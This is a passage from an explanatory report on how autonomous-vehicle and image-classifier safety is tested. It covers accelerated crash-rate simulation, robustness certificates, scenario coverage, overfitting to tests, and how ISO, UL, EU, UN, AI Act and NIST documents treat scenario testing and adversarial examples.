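O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six cars on a stretch of California motorway. They modelled human driving from recorded traffic, then repeatedly shifted the simulation towards its most dangerous runs. The resulting traffic tended to box in the tested car, and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. This method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary random sampling.

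That speed-up doesn't count the simulations used to learn which traffic is dangerous. In one experiment, 100,000 ordinary simulations put the rate of the rarest events at 20 per million, with a standard error of 14. The same number of weighted simulations gave the same rate with a standard error of 9. But O'Kelly and colleagues had first used 500,000 simulations to learn what to sample. Running all 600,000 as ordinary simulations would have cut the standard error to about 4.5. The method therefore saves simulations when testers can reuse what they learned or when learning takes fewer runs, as it did for a driving network that used camera images, where it took 20,000.

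Feng, Sun and colleagues, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), achieved much larger gains. A drive's weight is the product of the weights at each moment, so it can quickly become tiny. If a search doubles the probability of what happens at each of 100 moments, the drive's weight is about 10⁻³⁰. Feng and colleagues avoided this by letting the other vehicles behave normally almost all the time. They trained a neural network to choose the few moments when one vehicle should do something dangerous.

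In one highway simulation, the raw crash rate in dangerous traffic was 3.21 per 1,000 tests, compared with 0.000158 per 1,000 in natural traffic. The raw figure therefore overstated the danger by a factor of about 20,000. After weighting, the estimate agreed with the natural-traffic rate. Estimating the rate to within 30% took about 91,000 tests instead of 190 million, a 2,100-fold reduction. In other experiments, the reduction ranged from about a thousandfold to a hundred thousandfold. The same dangerous traffic also worked for testing a second driving system without retraining.

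The gain is larger partly because the crashes were rarer. When random sampling needs six million tests on average to produce one crash, a method that creates crashes deliberately can save many more tests than it could if crashes were common.

Liu and colleagues used this approach to estimate Autoware's crash rate from about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site. They found 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times their figure for human drivers. *TeraSim* (2025) had put Autoware at 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the human rate. The ratio to human drivers halved mainly because the human figure rose from 1.86 to 3.00 crashes per million miles. The two estimates may not be fully independent, since both papers report 936 hours of simulation.

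In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu and colleagues made simulated drivers occasionally fail to notice a neighbouring vehicle. Recorded traffic contains too few crashes to show directly how often drivers behave dangerously, so they adjusted the frequency of these failures until the simulated crashes resembled the official statistics. Simulated human traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in real traffic. This is a good check on the total, but the wrong mixture of errors could produce the same total, and a driving system might be much more vulnerable to some errors than people are.

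These results are mostly about decisions in traffic. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the correct positions of surrounding objects, so no classifier could fail. To estimate how often a classifier fails in practice, a tester would need similar data on how often each kind of light, weather and pose occurs.

### When a search finds nothing

No general formula converts an unsuccessful search into a failure rate. Its value as evidence depends on whether the search would have found a failure if one existed. Croce and Hein, for example, tested a model on which one attack never succeeded and another succeeded on most images.

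A tester can measure how well a search finds failures by planting some and checking how often it finds them. If a search finds a planted failure in half its runs, ten independent runs will all miss it only about 0.1% of the time. Ruiz and colleagues did something similar with side views of faces. But success on planted failures is evidence only about similar failures. If masked gradients hide a failure from an attack, running the attack ten times may not help.

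The exception is a search that tries every case. A tester who checks every one-pixel shift of an image and finds no errors has proved that none exist for those shifts of that image.

### How far a certificate reaches

A certificate proves that no perturbation of a given image within a set budget changes the classifier's prediction, even though there are far too many perturbations to test one by one. Unless the certificate contains a mistake, no later attack within that budget can overturn it.

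A robustness certificate covers only a small ball around one image. If two color photographs of 32 by 32 pixels show the same junction at noon and at dusk, and every value is 0.3 lower at dusk, the L2 distance between them is 0.3 × √3,072, or about 16.6. If each photograph has a certificate with a radius of 0.5, the two certificates cover 1.0 of that distance, or about 6%. The classifier could misclassify every image along the remaining 94% of the line between them without contradicting either certificate.

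Covering this one line would take 16 more certified images. If the camera angle and the weather also vary, in 18 steps each, the total rises to 18³, or 5,832 images. Ten such properties would require more than three trillion.

O'Kelly and colleagues similarly doubt that balls around test images cover a meaningful share of what a self-driving car might see, because the elements of a scene can combine in so many ways.

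Certificates can still support a statistical claim. If a tester draws 1,000 images at random and all of them have certificates for the correct label, then by the 3/n rule at most 0.3% of new images from the same source lack such a certificate. This bound applies only to that source, so a result from daytime photographs doesn't carry over to night driving. A system could also compute a certificate for each new image while in use. But nobody has labelled that image, so the certificate would show only that the classifier's label is stable, which doesn't make it correct.

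### Coverage of a scenario space

People who test driving scenarios often assume the kind of claim that a certificate proves. Liu and colleagues assume that a system that passes one test case will probably also pass similar cases, and they place the cases closer together where the situation is riskier. Autoware passed all 36 of their cases in which another vehicle cuts in, but their confidence in that result depends on the assumption, which they didn't prove. The assumption can fail because some bugs, like the one in the roundabout, appear only at a specific relative position that a set of fixed cases could easily skip. This is one reason they also run the traffic simulation.

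Coverage isn't a failure rate either. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring how much of the scenario space is dangerous without considering how likely each scenario is, which avoids the need for large amounts of traffic data. A crash rate is the same measure with each scenario weighted by its probability. Two systems that each fail in 1% of the space could therefore have very different crash rates if one fails only when a car ahead brakes from 90 mph and the other only when it brakes from 30 mph.

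The scenario space also leaves out every factor that nobody thought to include. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) describes a typical scenario with four numbers: the speeds of two vehicles, the distance between them and the acceleration of the other vehicle. A tester could try every combination of these numbers without learning whether the system fails on a wet road or behind a green car. The driving network that Mozumder and colleagues tested did fail behind a green car.

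More tests can't make up for a missing factor. Suppose the scenario space represents 90% of real driving, and the simulator never shows the other 10%, such as rain. After 1,000 random scenes without a failure, the most that a tester can conclude is:

failure rate ≤ 0.9 × 0.3% + 10% ≈ 10.3%.

Suppose a simulator has no rain, but it rains in 10% of the scenes the system will face in use. After a million simulated scenes without a failure, the upper limit on the system's failure rate is still just over 10%, because the system might fail every time it rains. To lower that limit, the tester has to add rain to the simulator or find other evidence about how the system performs in rain. In practice, the tester often doesn't know what share of real conditions the simulator leaves out.

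The crash rates from accelerated testing have the same gap. Feng and colleagues cite a model that divides a driving scene into six layers, but their work mainly covers two, road shape and moving objects, and weather is in another. Liu and colleagues limit their Autoware estimate to daytime driving in sunny or cloudy weather on roads with a 30 mph limit. Testing on ordinary roads doesn't require a list of factors, because rain, green cars and things nobody has thought of occur there at their natural frequency. Slow road testing is therefore a useful check on a fast simulator.

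### Training on the test's own failures

Developers use the failures they find to improve the system, as they should. But a test provides much weaker evidence of safety once the developer has trained on it.

Suppose 50 different conditions each occur once in 10,000 scenes and always cause a failure, so the failure rate is 0.5%. A test of 1,000 random scenes reveals about five of these conditions, and the developer fixes them. The system now passes the same 1,000 scenes, but about 45 conditions remain and the failure rate is about 0.45%. The 3/n rule would put the rate below 0.3%, but it doesn't apply because the developer chose the fixes using those scenes. A fresh set of 1,000 would produce about 4.5 failures.

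A fix can also cover fewer cases than it appears to. Alcorn and colleagues' retrained network handled new poses of the objects it had trained on, but still failed on most poses of other objects from the same classes.

Fresh scenes solve most of the problem, but not if the developer keeps trying until the system passes. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system on 1,000 fresh scenes each, and every version has a failure rate of 0.3%. Each version has a 5% chance of passing all its scenes, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The developer could release that version with a perfect result, although it is no safer than the others. To prevent this, the developer can choose the version first and then test it once on new scenes.

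Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial testing with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. They point out that an attack procedure that ignores the model under test always produces the same distribution of images, so a developer can collect samples and train a model that resists only that procedure. An attack that adapts to the model has no fixed distribution to learn, so PGD can still be informative about a model trained with PGD. But it has to be run against the new model, because images that fooled the old one test only whether the developer's repair still works.

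Randomised tests are also harder to memorise. Liu and colleagues vary the traffic on every lap to stop developers from tuning a system to the test. A developer could still tune it to patterns in the simulator, such as the particular ways its drivers make mistakes.

### The strongest case for each test

O'Kelly and colleagues doubt that any single method could certify a self-driving car. Each test can still support a specific claim within a larger safety argument.

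Pixel-level testing is easiest to justify when an attacker can alter the image file, because then it doesn't matter how rarely a perturbation would arise by chance. A certificate can support a claim such as "no change within this budget can hide the stop sign in any of these 500 recorded images". This claim is narrow, but proving it doesn't require a simulator or an estimate of how often any event occurs. O'Kelly and colleagues see a similar advantage in formally verified parts of a driving system, which provide evidence of safety even if traffic changes in ways the tester's model didn't predict.

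Semantic testing is the better choice for assessing the risk of accidents, because it identifies conditions that a developer can recognise and an operator can avoid. A company that finds its classifier unreliable in low sun can collect more pictures taken in low sun, or keep its cars off west-facing roads in the evening. If it also knows how often low sun occurs, it can estimate how much either step would lower the failure rate.

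Such estimates are better evidence that a system is dangerous than that it is safe. Autoware's estimated crash rate was about 1,000 times the human rate. Even if errors in the traffic model had inflated it a hundredfold, Autoware would still crash about ten times as often as a person. The test also gave Autoware perfect information about its surroundings, which probably made it look safer than it was. If a system's estimated crash rate were half the human rate, the conclusion that it is safer than a person would be wrong if errors in the traffic model had lowered the estimate by slightly more than a factor of two.

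## How do standards and regulators treat the two tests?

Safety standards and laws for road vehicles call for something close to semantic testing, but mostly leave deliberate attacks, including pixel-level ones, to separate cybersecurity rules. The table compares three voluntary vehicle standards (ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600), EU and UN rules for automated driving, and two general AI documents (Article 15 of the EU's AI Act and NIST's taxonomy of attacks). None sets a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

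| Document | Status in December 2026 | Varied driving scenarios | Small adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary, under revision | Yes | No, it excludes cyberattacks |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | Yes, for AI components | Only as part of robustness in general |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary | Yes, within a wider argument | If they matter to that argument |
| EU rules on automated driving | In force | Yes, with physical tests | No specific test |
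| UN Regulation 185 | Awaiting adoption | Yes, with coverage targets | Not in its coverage rules |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 | No, only resilience to errors in general | Yes, by name |
| NIST taxonomy | Voluntary | No | Describes them but requires nothing |

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448 covers hazards that can arise even when every part of a car works as designed. For example, a car can hit a pedestrian because its classifier doesn't recognise people in low sun. ISO (2026) describes the standard's aim as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in what the designers specified or limits on how well the system performs. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers broken parts. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 is still current, according to BSI's *BS ISO 21448:2022* (2022), and a revision was at the working-draft stage in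 July 2026.

ISO (2022) sorts scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. Before Mozumder and colleagues ran their search, a green vehicle ahead was an unknown, unsafe scenario for their driving network. The search made it known, and a successful repair would also make it safe. The developer then has to argue that the remaining unknown, unsafe scenarios are rare enough to accept. Simulation, track tests, road tests and analysis can all support that argument, and the standard doesn't set a required amount of any of them.

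ISO 21448 excludes cyberattacks, so which standard covers a wrong label can depend on the cause. If a bump in the road shifts the camera's image by one pixel and the label changes, that is a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448. The vehicle cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, applies if an intruder alters the image file to get the same result. A sticker on a stop sign doesn't fit either standard very well, because it is a deliberate attack that doesn't touch the car's electronics.

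ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to AI components. A developer starts from a safety goal for the whole vehicle and works out what the component and its training data must achieve. In the earlier braking example, the goal of stopping from 50 km/h might become a requirement that the detector never miss an obstacle 12 to 19 m away for as long as half a second. The developer may also have to specify robustness, so a pixel-level test could count as evidence, but the developer would have to choose and justify the perturbation budget.

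UL 4600, first published in the United States in 2020, is built around the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It lists topics the argument must address and requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't specify how many scenarios a car must pass. A developer can use either kind of test as evidence but must explain why the result supports the safety claim.

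### The European Union's rules

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers driverless vehicles that work in a set area, on a set route or in a car park. A national authority must approve each type before it goes on sale. The manufacturer has to consider normal traffic, failures of its own equipment, and critical scenarios, even exceptionally unlikely ones. Critical scenarios include heavy rain and low sun that dazzles a camera. Parameter values shouldn't be limited to those already recorded in databases.

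Some of the regulation's requirements are precise enough to use as pass criteria in a closed-loop test. Suppose another vehicle cuts in front of a driverless car while travelling 40 km/h slower. If the passengers are seated and belted, the car must avoid a collision whenever it is more than 1.18 seconds from impact, which is about 13 m at that speed difference. These figures match a quarter-second delay followed by braking at 6 m/s². If the detector added another half second of delay, the car would hit the other vehicle at a relative speed of about 29 km/h. The requirement therefore indirectly limits how long a classifier can be wrong. It applies in all environmental conditions, but only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

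The regulation also requires manufacturers to show "adequate robustness" of perception against faulty sensor data and bad conditions. It gives no number for this and covers attacks under a separate cybersecurity approval, so a manufacturer could satisfy it without running PGD.

A manufacturer can't get approval through simulation alone. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, with obstacles such as a stationary pedestrian, a fallen bicycle and a ball. It also chooses the combinations of speed, target position and road curvature, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune the car to a known test.

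### Who checks the simulator?

A manufacturer that wants to use simulated results has to show that the simulator is credible for that purpose. Under the EU regulation, this involves several steps:

1. State what the simulator is for, what it assumes and where it stops being reliable.
2. Check the code for mistakes and estimate its numerical errors.
3. Vary the simulator's own parameters to find out which ones affect the results most.
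4. Compare its results with physical measurements, using a measure and an accuracy threshold set in advance.
5. Estimate the remaining uncertainty and add a safety margin if necessary.

For example, if simulated distances to a pedestrian can be wrong by 0.5 m and the car must stay 2 m away, the manufacturer might require 2.5 m in simulation.

In step 4, the manufacturer can compare how often the system detects objects, how positions and speeds change over time, or when the car starts to brake. It can check the camera model separately or the complete simulator, and it has to justify its own tolerance for differences. It puts the results in a "simulation handbook". The authority must assess this documentation and can choose to run physical tests of the complete simulator.

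These are reasonable checks, but a simulator could pass them and still hide failures. A detector might recognise 95% of pedestrians both in simulation and on the track but miss different pedestrians in each, so the detection rates would match even though the simulator predicted none of the real misses. The regulation accepts detection rate as a measure and doesn't specifically require a count of tests passed in simulation but failed in reality. In the studies of reduced-scale vehicles described earlier, such failures were much more common than false alarms.

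### The United Nations regulations

The United Nations has produced two parallel sets of rules because countries belong to two different vehicle agreements. A Global Technical Regulation was established on 24 June 2026 with the support of the EU, the United States, China, Japan and eight others, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a collection of session reports. The regulation doesn't bind countries directly. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, but can give notice that it won't.

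Under the other text, draft Regulation 185, countries would recognise one another's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July 2026. It counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months, so its status will be settled at the end of January 2027.

Japan's representative described both texts as relying less on fixed tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from cars in use, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The safety case must include evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria, and a June amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulator.

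Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the draft's rules on scenarios. Manufacturers must explain how they generate and select scenarios, and give the "methodology, metrics, and targets" behind their claim of reasonable coverage. An assessor then checks whether the three kinds of test together cover enough. Under these rules, a large total of miles or simulations isn't enough by itself. Foretellix, which sells software that measures coverage, overstates this when it says that miles driven don't count as evidence, since real-world testing is one of the three kinds.

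"Reasonable" coverage leaves a lot to judgement. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission proposed guidance that would assess coverage by operating environment, driving skill, type of scenario and compliance with road rules, with a footnote that none of these is sufficient alone. Another Commission proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs encourages manufacturers to justify the number of scenarios they chose but removes references to statistical methods for deciding it. A manufacturer could then justify choosing 100 scenarios, although passing 100 random ones would only put the failure rate below about 3%.

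### Attacks in the AI Act and NIST's taxonomy

The AI Act comes closer to requiring pixel-level tests. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The robustness requirement covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The cybersecurity requirement covers, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples and other kinds of attack. The Act doesn't limit adversarial examples to tiny changes, so an attack with a printed sticker could count too. Providers have to document their tests, but Article 15 doesn't specify an attack to run or a score to reach.

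These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as searching a crowd for a particular face, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists a headline announcing that the amending law is in force.

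Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to most cars. The AI Act leaves vehicles under the EU's existing approval laws and obliges the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Article 15 therefore mentions adversarial examples but doesn't directly govern the stop-sign classifiers that researchers often use to illustrate them.

NIST's taxonomy gives developers a shared vocabulary for describing attacks, sorted by the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage at which the attack happens. When written in Mądry and colleagues' form, both the semantic and the pixel-level search could produce what NIST calls an evasion attack, in which someone changes an input to a trained model. The taxonomy also covers defences such as adversarial training and randomised smoothing, and their limits. Ordinary fog and glare fall outside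 it because they involve no attacker.

### How much of a safety case rests on simulation?

In 2020, Waymo published an account of how it decides whether its driverless cars are ready. It assesses three layers: the hardware, the driving behaviour and the company's operations. It uses simulation mainly to assess driving behaviour, by testing particular scenarios and simulating deployments of the software.

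Waymo doesn't give a percentage for how much of its safety argument depends on simulation, and the share of miles driven in simulation is a poor substitute. At that time it reported about 15 billion simulated miles and 20 million on public roads, so 99.9% of the miles were simulated. But showing that the brakes work requires physical evidence, however many miles the software has driven in a simulator, while the case that the car handles rare near-collisions might lose most of its support if the simulations turned out to be wrong.

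A more useful measure would be to list each safety claim and check whether the other evidence would still support it without the simulation results. Outsiders can't do this with Waymo's published account because it describes the methods but not all of the evidence for each claim.

### Who chooses the scenarios?

The main criticism of the safety-case approach is that the company making the argument also chooses much of the evidence. Consumer Reports (2026) warned that safety cases in the United States could become "unreviewed self-attestations", since manufacturers there certify their own vehicles and the regulator mostly steps in after the vehicles are on the road. It asked for independent assessment and objected that the UN benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", means little until someone decides how to measure it.

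In a Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported a "vision test" to show that a self-driving car detects vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver, and another 20% somewhat supported it. A semantic test could serve this purpose if an independent body chose the scenes.

Associations of carmakers and suppliers told the UN forum that safety cases ensure high levels of safety while leaving room for innovation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' session reports. This is a stronger argument against fixed tests than against independent review, because a company can design its own tests and still have someone else check them. The UN texts provide for assessors and confirmatory tests, so the complaint about self-attestation applies mainly to how the United States might adopt them.

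The EU's rules for vehicles with automated parking show why the choice of test object matters. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) removed the limit of 1,500 registrations a year for these vehicles and added new tests. In one, the tester places the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path at places such as the far side of a curve or the top of a ramp. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. A system that couldn't detect a crawling toddler might pass with a model of a standing child. The car would still be legally required to avoid all collisions, and the authority sets the pass criteria and can demand extra scenarios, but someone there would have to think of testing with a crawling toddler.

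Proposals for the UN guidance would give assessors a similar power. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one from the engineering body SAE International would let assessors identify scenarios that the manufacturer left out and ask for more evidence. They could also change starting conditions or test beyond the conditions the system was designed for. The manufacturer and the assessor would have to agree on the procedure, and the variations would have to suit what the simulator can do.

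That last condition could be a serious limitation. Under a Commission proposal, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, confirmatory tests can be run in simulation but should stay within what the simulator can do. An assessor who uses the manufacturer's simulator would then miss whatever it leaves out, so the EU has good reason to keep requiring physical tests.

The definition of "other road users" in the UN texts can affect which scenarios count. An expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals in it. Others asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the experts postponed the decision, although the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.
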